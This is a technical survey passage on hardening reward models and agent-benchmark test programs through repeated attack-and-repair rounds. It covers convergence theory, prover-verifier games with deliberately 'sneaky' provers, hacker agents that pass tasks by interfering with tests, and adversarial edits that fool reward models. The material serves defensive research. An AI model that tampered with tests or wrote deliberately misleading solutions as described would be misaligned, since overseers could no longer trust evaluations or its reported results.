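This shows a gap in the proof, but APRM may still converge. Multiplying the generator's payoffs by 4 would not change the ranking of its strategies, and it would make the coefficients 4 and −4, which cancel. With that change, any positive regularization is enough in the simplified game. In the full game, the reward model can treat each step differently, and no single multiplier cancels all the interactions, so a convergence proof would need a different argument.

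In practice, both stabilizing measures seem to help, since removing either the variety bonus or OGDA lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points with one solver.

The simplified game also has an equilibrium that would be useless to a developer, in which the generator always makes an error and the reward model rejects everything. The reward model does best by rejecting everything because every step is wrong, and the generator does best by continuing to make errors because it would lose a point for a correct step. The actual training avoids this by including gold steps, which the theorem's payoffs leave out.

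Juneja and colleagues caution that their existence theorem concerns policies, meaning probabilities over actions, while training adjusts a neural network's weights. There may not be a setting of the weights that produces the equilibrium, and even if there is, gradient training may not find it. They say that they don't claim to find the equilibrium, although they advertise provable convergence to one in their introduction.

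### When repeated retraining settles

A different theory considers a single model whose predictions change the data it is later retrained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will default on a loan. The bank charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default, and then retrains its model on the results.

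Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that result from using it. Each round of retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

For a reward model, D(θ) consists of labeled pairs from a policy trained against it. The loop has settled when retraining returns the same parameters, which Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point. They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

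ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. When the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution shifts by at most ε.
- γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change.
- β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, three rounds remove at least 87.5% of the distance. If it is 0.9, they are guaranteed to remove only 27%.

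The condition can't be relaxed without further assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never converges because one assumption fails. In one, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0, much like the cycle between exploits A and B. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), adds that even when every assumption holds, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop when the updates become small.

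Keeping older data helps somewhat in this theory too. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) analyze retraining on the average of the last two datasets. In a closely related setting, this raises the limit on the ratio that must stay below 1 for ordinary retraining to converge, to about 1.155. The stable points are the same, so the older data help the loop settle but don't improve where it settles.

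### Why the condition is hard to meet with reward models

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the original γ doesn't exist. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the theory fit neural networks better by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions.

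The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't quite meet this weaker requirement. Its curvature at a margin of m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at a margin of 3 and approaches zero as the margin grows. To meet it, a developer would have to limit the scores or add a regularization term.

The sensitivity condition is a bigger problem. If two responses have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the reward model can switch the policy from one to the other. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimizing a flawed reward can cause such a switch. It cites Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading human judges as a real case, though bugs in that experiment weaken the evidence.

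A KL penalty makes the policy change more gradually. When the difference between two responses' scores changes by 0.1, the optimal policy's odds between them change by a factor of e^(0.1/τ), where τ is the penalty's coefficient. The factor is 1.1 when τ is 1 and 2.7 when τ is 0.1, but about 22,000 when τ is 0.01.

Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to their own loop and conclude that the sensitivity condition generally fails with PPO, so convergence isn't guaranteed. Their gains shrank after three rounds, which is consistent with convergence, but four rounds are too few to tell.

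### A settled point can be a bad one

The loop can converge while an exploit remains. If the policy repeats the prompt in every response, both responses in each pair sampled from it contain the repetition. Labels on those pairs can't correct the reward model's bonus for repetition, so the next policy repeats the prompt again.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable point from an optimal one, where the model has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from its use. They show that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how quickly the loss changes from one data point to another. They are therefore close when the data aren't very sensitive to the model (small ε) and the loss curves strongly (large γ). Without such conditions, they can be far apart. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that retraining can settle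 on a much worse model than the best one even when the data shift in a simple way, and that adding regularization can correct this.

Even the optimal point in this theory isn't quite what a developer wants, because the loss measures only how well the reward model predicts labels. A reward model could have a very low loss if it led the policy to write a mixture of decent answers and gibberish, since such pairs are easy to rank. Its loss would be higher if it led to a better policy whose responses differed only in subtle ways. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good, and a developer would need to measure the policy's quality separately.

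### A different problem: preparing for the worst reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses similar game-theoretic language for a method that never retrains the reward model. Its adversary chooses what the true reward might be, rather than which responses to write, and the method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst choice. It adds no labels and leaves the reward model's flaws in place.

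The adversary can't choose just any reward. On the responses of a reference policy, such as the starting policy, its choice must have a correlation of ρ with the reward model's score. Rescale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on those responses. If s is the trained policy's average score from the reward model, its true reward is guaranteed to exceed the reference policy's by at least

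ρs − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − s²).

Here χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved, and it rises especially fast when the policy favors responses that used to be rare. The method trains the policy to maximize this guaranteed gain.

The guarantee is positive only if χ² is less than s²/(1 − ρ²). When the correlation ρ is 0.9, χ² can be up to 5.3 times s². When ρ is 0.4, the value Liu and colleagues used in their RLHF experiment, χ² can be only up to 1.2 times s², so almost any movement that doesn't raise the score cancels the guarantee.

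They also prove that their algorithm converges, though convergence here means that the policy approaches the best solution to the worst-case problem. Part of the remaining error comes from estimating how much more often the policy writes each response than the reference policy does. That part shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

The guarantee disappears if the policy writes something that the reference policy never writes. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward of such responses, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. The method therefore keeps the policy away from unfamiliar responses, while retraining is meant to identify which of them are good. A developer could use both, since retraining might raise the reward model's correlation with the true reward and so allow the policy to move further from the reference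 policy.

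## How many rounds help when correctness can be checked

No theorem gives the number of rounds a developer needs, so it has to be found by experiment. Adv-RM's gains stopped after two rounds, and the gains from relabeling the policy's outputs shrank after three. It is hard to tell why. Few exploits may have remained, the search may have been too weak to find more, or, in Adv-RM's case, wrong labels may have limited the reward model.

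Wrong labels are mostly not a problem when answers can be checked. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer. If progress stops on such a task, the problem is probably in the search for exploits or the repair of the scorer.

Researchers have studied two kinds of loop on tasks where correctness can be checked. In prover–verifier games, they retrain a neural network scorer every round, while in hacker–fixer loops a language model edits a test program that serves as the scorer.

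### Five rounds of a prover–verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier, on grade-school mathematics problems. On each problem, the prover was rewarded for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct if it was playing the helpful role or incorrect if it was playing the sneaky role. The sneaky prover is therefore a trained attacker, and a program labels its solutions by comparing their final answers with the known ones.

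Each round had two phases:

1. A new verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Its data mixed solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. A new prover trained against that verifier with PPO.

Only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifiers changed between rounds. The number of solutions stayed the same, so any improvement came from better data rather than more data. The relabeling experiments by Wolf and colleagues had left it partly open which of the two was responsible.

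To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from each of five rounds. They counted the training steps until a prover was wrong 95% of the time and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The count rose over the rounds, and smaller verifiers needed more rounds to become robust. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted these attacks for 8,000 steps after a single retraining. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the last of the five rounds.

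The verifiers also became more accurate. When Kirchner and colleagues mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem, later verifiers more often gave the highest score to a correct one.

Part of the upward trend may reflect tuning, because Kirchner and colleagues chose the mixture of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness increased from round to round at one verifier size. The trend also disappeared when they used a reward that prioritized the prover's role over convincing the verifier. With that reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize errors. Adv-RM could have the same problem, since its losing responses all come from the attacker and its winning responses all come from the starting policy.

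### Effects on human checkers and on accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. In the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end they did as well on these solutions as on the original model's, although the trained prover solved more problems.

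The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the errors became subtler. The pilot study had design flaws, but its result is another sign that labels may become less accurate in later rounds.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an accuracy of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

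### Relabeling with known answers

In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier, as in ordinary RLHF. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's data. This relabels the policy's own outputs with almost no errors.

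The collapse generally came later with each round, although one of the smaller verifiers got somewhat worse partway through. Medium-sized verifiers improved the most. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without collapsing. But the retrained verifiers did not always resist sneaky provers for longer. In another flawed pilot study, people became no better at judging the solutions.

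### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's job between two models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver only to answer correctly, then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check, without changing the final answer. In its sneaky role, the translator was given the correct answer and generated an argument for a different one.

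The experiment ran for eight rounds. In each round, the verifier was retrained from its original weights on solutions from every round so far, with each round's solutions counting twice as much as those from the round before. By the end, the first trained translator supplied less than 1% of the data, so old exploits stayed in the training data but had little weight.

The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A prover trained in a version of the original game was correct only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of this gap may be because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Its training also ended at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores.

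The sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests a more robust verifier. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the solutions more easily, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. The faithful translation from round 8 gives 42 and 126, then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation gives the same two numbers, then 126 as the answer. The faithful version is shorter than before, but it omits the addition, which is the step that would show a reader why 168 is right and 126 is wrong.

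### Loops that repair a test program

Benchmarks for AI agents ask a language model to complete tasks on a computer, and a test program decides whether it succeeded. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by interfering with the test. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used three agents to repair such programs:

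- The hacker, which is the attacker in this loop, gets up to three attempts per round to pass without doing the task.
- The fixer edits the test program to block the exploit.
- The solver attempts the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver passes.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop of attacks and repairs with Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker could read the test program, which helped it find exploits that a stronger model might find without reading it. Fixers working on tasks with similar test software shared their repairs. The researchers then tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the program.

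On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, up to ten rounds of attack and repair reduced the stronger model's success rate from 39% to 17%. When the model received descriptions of published exploits, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the rate fell to 0% by round 8, from 76% without the descriptions and from 62% with them. The KernelBench rates come from a single task because the 100 tasks in the loop share the same test software.

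Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, added a step before the first round. They moved the test program to a separate environment and copied over only the files it needed to judge. They then ran up to 15 rounds with a small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, in the loop and tested the results with stronger models. The table gives the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

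| State of the test program | Honest attempts | Attacks without reading the program | Attacks after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Isolated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

After isolation, the first five rounds produced 94% of the further improvement against attackers that couldn't read the program and 70% against those that could. The success rate of attackers that could read it was still falling by about one percentage point per round between rounds 5 and 15. Later rounds therefore mattered mainly against these attackers, which still succeeded most of the time at the end.

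The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks. On 53 KernelBench tasks, with the related model GPT-5.6-Terra in the loop, Opus 5's success rate fell from 93% to zero without access to the program, but only from 98% to 81% with access. On 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, it fell from 90% to 35% without access and from 99% to 74% with access.

More rounds helped only if the loop's own attacker was good enough. When Zeng and colleagues stopped that attacker from reading the test program, Opus 5's success rate without access was 27% after two rounds and 26% after 15.

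They also tested whether the rounds were necessary by using a one-shot method, which collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated program and then made a single repair, with the same checks on honest solutions. Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of attacks without access and 83.3% with it, so the one-shot repair did worse than two rounds of the loop. In one task, the single repair relied on a tool that a submission could alter. The loop had made a similar repair, but its attacker exploited the tool in the next round and the fixer then removed the dependence.

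Some of the loop's advantage over the one-shot method may come from extra repair work rather than renewed attacks. The loop could make many repairs where the one-shot method made one, and it cost about $1.45 per task instead of $0.24.

### Checking that honest solutions still pass

Repairs to a test program can stop attacks by rejecting honest solutions too, as happened on KernelBench. At round 5, the repaired test program accepted 5% or fewer of Gemini's attacks but none of its honest solutions. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had checked each repair with a fixed reference solution instead of a solver that writes new ones. The reference solution did not use the standard way of submitting a custom program, so the check missed repairs that blocked that method.

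Zhong and colleagues later had a fixer relax the faulty rules. This raised Gemini's honest pass rate on the round 8 program from 0% to 98% and left its attack success at zero. The same change to the round 5 program also raised the honest pass rate to 98%, but it let through 61% of Gemini's attacks without descriptions. The round 5 program had seemed secure largely because it rejected honest work.

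A solver that writes new solutions is a better check, but it can miss small losses. The Terminal Bench loop had such a solver, and the honest pass rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. Ten repairs that each reject 1.5% of the remaining honest solutions would cause about the same drop (0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 ≈ 65.2/76.1), and a single honest attempt would almost never reveal the fault in any one of them.

Zeng and colleagues checked repairs in three ways. A reviewer model looked for edits that changed the task, a replay ran all the stored honest solutions, and a new solver attempted the task without seeing the test program. In one task, a repair passed all 11 replays but failed the third check because it blocked a file that the new solver's program needed. The fixer then restored the file and kept the rest of the repair.

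With all three checks, Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal Bench fell by about two points over the whole process, to 91.2%, compared with 71.2% without any checks. Replay mattered most, since removing it alone lowered the final rate to 87.6%, while removing either of the other checks did not lower it. The checks worked less well on SETA, where honest pass rates fell by four to eight points depending on the model.

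Language models often write tests that are too strict. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that 61.9% of model-written tests meant to block exploits were defective, and most of the tests rejected the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that writes plausible but wrong programs for the software benchmark SWE-bench and adds tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the method's developers inspected all 500 tasks in one version of the benchmark and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the reference solution. They corrected or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

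### What carries over to learned reward models

Some of these lessons should apply to reward models. Attacking each repaired version exposes faults that many attacks on the original can miss. Giving the attacker more information than the policy has can partly make up for the attacker being a weaker model.

Developers can also adapt the check on honest solutions to reward models. After each retraining, they can test whether stored good responses still outscore bad ones, then repeat the test with newly written responses. The stored set should include unusual good responses, such as an explanation written as a dialogue, because ordinary ones may not reveal a new bias, just as the reference solution did not on KernelBench.

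The largest single improvement came from isolation, which has no counterpart for reward models. Isolation cut Opus 5's success without access from 70% to 30% before any repairs, because submissions could no longer interfere with the test program directly. A reward model has to read the response it scores, so developers can't isolate it from the text that exploits it.

Repairs also last longer in a program than in a reward model. A rule that blocks an exploit stays in force until someone edits it, and developers can change one rule without touching the others. Retraining a reward model adjusts its weights together, so correcting one error can weaken an earlier correction or create a new error. Developers can check for weakened corrections by testing every new reward model on all the exploits found so far.

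Even repairs to a program can be lost. At round 11 of the KernelBench loop, a fixer narrowed a rule that was too strict. In the next two rounds, it copied the strict version back from the shared repairs, and the honest pass rate fell from 94% to zero. But the researchers could find the faulty lines and relax them, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

A program can also block a whole class of exploits with one rule, while a network has to generalize from examples. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that approved certain meaningless responses. Training the judge to reject the known ones reduced the average number of wrong approvals during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other text that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

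### When to stop

The failure of the old exploits is a poor reason to stop repairing a benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten agent benchmarks and had a coding agent repair each one. The original exploits then almost always failed, but a new audit found that the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds reduced that share to below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The other six often had basic design faults that could not be fixed by editing the code, such as running the agent and the test in the same process.

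Stopping after a fixed number of rounds limits the work but does not show whether exploits remain. It works best when earlier measurements show where the gains level off. Based on the Terminal Bench results, five rounds would be reasonable against attackers that can't read the program but too few against those that can.

Many loops stop when their own attacker fails. To show how well this rule worked on KernelBench, the table gives the percentage of attacks by stronger models that still succeeded after each version of Zhong and colleagues' loop ended.

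| Attacker in the loop | Repairs shared between tasks | Why the loop ended | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published exploits | Claude Opus 4.7, no descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | – | – | 62 | 61 |
| Could not read the program | No | Attacker failed at round 2 | 52 | 61 |
| Could not read the program | Yes | Attacker failed at round 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Could read the program | No | Attacker failed at round 8 | 2 | 0 |
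| Could read the program | Yes | Time ran out after 14 rounds | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the loop's attacker had stopped finding exploits, but Opus still succeeded as often as before the repairs. In the last row, the loop's attacker was still finding exploits at the end, although both stronger models had been failing since round 8. A rule that stops the loop when its attacker stops finding exploits can therefore end it too early, or keep it running after extra rounds have stopped helping against stronger models.

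The loop can also stop by chance, because both hacker–fixer loops gave the attacker only three attempts. An attacker that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts will fail three times in a row 34% of the time. At 95% confidence, three failures rule out only success rates above 63%, and ruling out rates above 10% takes 29 failures in a row. The risk of stopping by chance also accumulates over the rounds, which is why Angluin's method runs more random tests for each successive proposal.

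Repeated attempts can also get a bad answer past a scorer that looks reliable on single answers. A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent bad answers. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) gives a procedure that holds the expected share of false acceptances below a chosen level in systems that keep proposing answers until a verifier accepts one.

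Zhong and colleagues recommend letting the attacker read the program for the first eight rounds and withholding it for the last two. The attacker finds difficult exploits in the early rounds, and the last two test the program under realistic conditions. But an attacker without access gives up more easily, so its failure to find an exploit is weaker evidence than the same failure by an attacker with access.

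A new, stronger attacker gives a better test. After 15 rounds on Terminal Bench, Opus 5 still succeeded in 12% of attacks without reading the program, so a developer who required such an attacker to fail before stopping would have continued. But once the developer repairs the exploits this attacker finds, the attacker becomes part of the loop, and the developer needs another one for the final measurement.

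Even that measurement is a weaker test than policy training, because Zeng and colleagues gave each outside attacker three attempts per task, while a policy in reinforcement learning makes thousands and learns from the reward for each. They have not yet trained policies against the repaired programs. A developer who retrains a reward model should therefore also train a new policy against it for as long as the planned run, and check the policy's true quality along the way.

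## Whether retraining protects against attacks it was not trained on

Adv-RM retrains a reward model on about 2,000 attacks, a tiny sample of the bad responses that a language model could write. Two rounds of retraining can be enough only if what the reward model learns from those attacks also applies to others. If it learns only to recognize attacks like the ones it has seen, every new kind of search will find more exploits.

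The number of retraining rounds needed depends heavily on how much each round weakens exploits it did not target. Suppose a reward model has 20 kinds of exploit, each scoring 3 points above a better response, and a KL penalty makes any lead below 0.3 points harmless. Each round removes one kind completely and cuts the lead of every remaining kind by a fraction g. If g is one half, the leads fall to 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.19, so four rounds are enough. If g is one tenth, the last kind still leads by 0.4 points after 19 rounds, so the developers have to fix all 20 kinds one at a time.

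The case for a trained attacker depends on g being large. Relabeling can work with a smaller g, because each round labels the latest policy's outputs. Anyone who expects policies to keep finding new exploits is assuming that g is small. The earlier results only hint at how large g is. Some of the counseling policy's habits after retraining were new, and ARA's auditor recognized related exploits better than unrelated ones. Stronger attackers still got past test programs that a weaker attacker had helped to repair.

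### Four attacks and five kinds of training

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured transfer more directly. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model with different defenses and attacked each version in four ways:

- Character and word edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
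- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens, using the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score. This requires access to the model's weights.
- Language-model swaps replace words or tokens with ones that a separate language model finds plausible in context, which leaves the text more readable.
- Inserted sentences come from Wikipedia or web pages and have nothing to do with the response.

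The first three attacks start from a response that people rejected and keep changing it until it outscores the preferred response, for up to 512 steps. At each step, the search scores 256 variants and keeps the best 16. The fourth attack adds a sentence to the preferred response and succeeds if the score rises at all, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of the other three.

Three of the five training methods use edits of the same kinds as the attacks: character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. The training code makes one such edit to each response and adds a penalty to the loss:

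w · max(0, r(x, edited) − r(x, original))².

An edited copy that scores half a point higher than its original adds 0.25w to the loss, and one that scores lower adds nothing. Nobody labels the copies, because the method assumes that these edits never improve a response. The fourth method, projected gradient descent (PGD), leaves the text unchanged and slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increases the loss. The fifth trains the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores.

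None of the methods uses language-model swaps, so that attack is new to every version of the reward model. The methods create their edits during a single training run, so the experiment shows what a reward model learns from a kind of attack but doesn't measure how many rounds it needs.

### Which training carried over to which attack

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in parentheses. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

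| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| Character and word edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| PGD | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
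| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

Training on gradient-guided swaps also protected well against character and word edits. At the strongest setting, it cut the success rate of those edits to 30.3%, almost as low as the 29.7% from training on the edits themselves. Protection was weaker in the other direction. After strong training on character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 42.0% after training on the swaps.

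Both of these attacks leave garbled text, so a reward model can resist both by giving garbled text lower scores. Doing so helps less against language-model swaps. Strong training on gradient-guided swaps gave the best protection against them, but the attack still succeeded 89.7% of the time, although it needed an average of 140 steps instead of 49.

The gains from inserting sentences nearly disappeared only with training on inserted sentences. PGD training made the insertion attack more successful at two of its three strengths, raising the success rate from 2.3% to about 4%. Paraphrase training did little against any attack, so Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method, which uses the other four.

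The combined method resisted character edits and gradient-guided swaps better than any single method at medium strength, and it matched the best result on inserted sentences. It rarely stopped language-model swaps, the one attack left out of its training, but successful attacks of this kind took about 70 steps on average, up from about 45.

That success rate probably overstates the reward model's errors. In one example, the rejected response was a guide to building a racial slur generator. After 195 swaps, its last step warned that sharing such content was dangerous and that generating it was illegal. This partly justified a higher score, although the first five steps were unchanged. A swap that makes sense in context can improve a response, which violates the test's assumption.

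Training on a larger amount of ordinary data can also help, but not reliably. Skywork trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 26 million preference pairs, apparently without adversarial training. It resisted language-model swaps better than the combined method did, although the attack still succeeded 89.7% of the time, with an average of 180 steps. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter version was easier to fool with all four attacks.

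### Weak attacks make a model look robust

Tamber and colleagues also show how much measured transfer depends on the effort put into the attack, though they tested a retriever, a model that finds passages for a search query, rather than a reward model. After the retriever had strong training on character and word edits, an attack that scored up to 8,192 variants succeeded 9.3% of the time, and one that scored up to 131,072 succeeded 78.0% of the time.

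Without the training, the smaller search succeeded 72.2% of the time and the larger one 99.7%. A researcher who ran only the smaller search would conclude that training had prevented 87% of successful attacks, but the figure under the larger search is 22%.

### Policies trained against the combined reward model

A policy in ordinary training is also a new kind of attacker for these reward models, because it writes fluent responses and doesn't search through thousands of misspellings. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against combined reward models at medium and high strength. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' responses to prompts from two public benchmarks.

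The judge preferred the policies trained with the combined reward models in 52% to 54% of the comparisons that were not ties. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average lead was 0.07 with a KL penalty weight of 0.01 and 0.10 with a weight of 0.02. These differences are small but statistically significant.

The policies also tended to stay closer to the starting policy, particularly at high strength, but the evidence suggests that this alone does not explain the improvement. Doubling the KL weight also restrains a policy, yet with the ordinary reward model it reduced the policy's lead over the starting policy from 0.29 to 0.21. With the combined reward models, the lead fell only from 0.34 to 0.32.

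The high-strength reward model predicted held-out preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one, with a loss of 0.158 against 0.157. The medium-strength model's loss was 0.154. Even so, policies trained with the high-strength model outperformed those trained with the ordinary one and did about as well as those trained with the medium-strength one. Tamber and colleagues attribute this to robustness that static tests don't measure. Held-out loss is measured only on ordinary pairs, so a reward model can do slightly worse on them and still guide training better. The difference of 0.001 between the high-strength and ordinary models is also too small to mean much.

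This is encouraging evidence of transfer, because training on crude edits helped with fluent text. But Tamber and colleagues compared only the final policies and did not track true quality during training, so we can't tell from their results whether the defenses delayed a decline, as Adv-RM did.

### Held-out kinds of bad answer

Policies often exploit a reward model through what a response says, for example by flattering the user or citing a false authority. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested whether protection against some faults of this kind transfers to others. They collected 1,203 pairs of good and bad responses covering 13 kinds of fault. Eight kinds concern law and compliance, such as invented authority, missing steps in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. The other five, which they used only for testing, cover answers to a slightly different question and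 polished writing that hides errors.

Eight reward models were fine-tuned on roughly 160 legal preference pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 7 percentage points on the legal faults each model had originally ranked least accurately. On the held-out faults, it rose by about 3 points for off-topic answers and 1 point for polished but flawed ones. Most of the gain on held-out faults came from the two models that improved most on the legal faults.

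The amount of ordinary data affected how well retraining carried over to faults it did not cover. A 7-billion-parameter model called RM-Mistral improved by about 16 points on its worst legal faults, which it was trained on, whether the ratio of ordinary examples to examples of the faults was three to one or five to one. But its accuracy on polished, flawed answers, which it was not trained on, rose from 71.5% to 76.2% with the five-to-one ratio and fell to 64.8% with the three-to-one ratio.

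Liu and colleagues propose a different repair, HARVE, that needs no retraining. A reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its final activations. HARVE takes pairs of responses that the model ranks wrongly, finds the directions in which those activations differ between the bad and good responses, and reduces or reverses the weight on those directions. On the targeted faults, HARVE helped much more than fine-tuning did. On held-out faults, it raised accuracy on off-topic answers by about 6 points on average but lowered it by about 1 point on polished, flawed answers. Liu and colleagues did not train policies against any of these reward models.

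### An earlier test with human attackers

Researchers at Redwood Research tried a similar loop on a safety classifier several years earlier. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject any continuation of a story that injured a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. They attacked it in three rounds and added the new examples to its training data each time:

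1. Contractors wrote failures by hand.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those failures, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that suggested replacement words and showed which words most affected the classifier's score.

The researchers removed an ordinary example for each one they added, which kept the training set at 166,210 examples. The improvement therefore did not come from having more data.

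Before the three rounds, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a new failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterward they needed 26 minutes with it and 44 without. The classifier's performance on ordinary stories did not change noticeably, and every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries.

Some of the protection carried over from one attack to another. Training the classifier on failures written by hand, and then on paraphrases of them, made it harder to fool with the rewriting tool before it had trained on any of the tool's output. Most of the failures found in the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions, so retraining had mostly missed these weaknesses rather than created them.

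But the doubled search time measures how well the classifier resists these contractors' search habits as well as the tool they used. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died earlier. After about an hour with the same tool, a researcher with different habits found a serious failure, getting the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

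Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it when two classifiers disagreed, much as Adv-RM does. It often produced harmless text that one classifier wrongly rejected, instead of text describing injuries that the other wrongly accepted. The same labeling problem arises when only the second reward model underrates a good answer in an unusual style. The attacker's examples also lacked variety.

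### How to test transfer properly

Testing this properly requires holding out whole methods of attack, because success on new examples of a familiar method shows only that the reward model has learned that method. With four methods, researchers could train four reward models, each on a different set of three, and test each model on the method left out of its training. They would also need one reward model trained on all four methods and one trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

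The share of protection that transfers is then

(success after ordinary training − success when the method is held out) / (success after ordinary training − success when the method is included).

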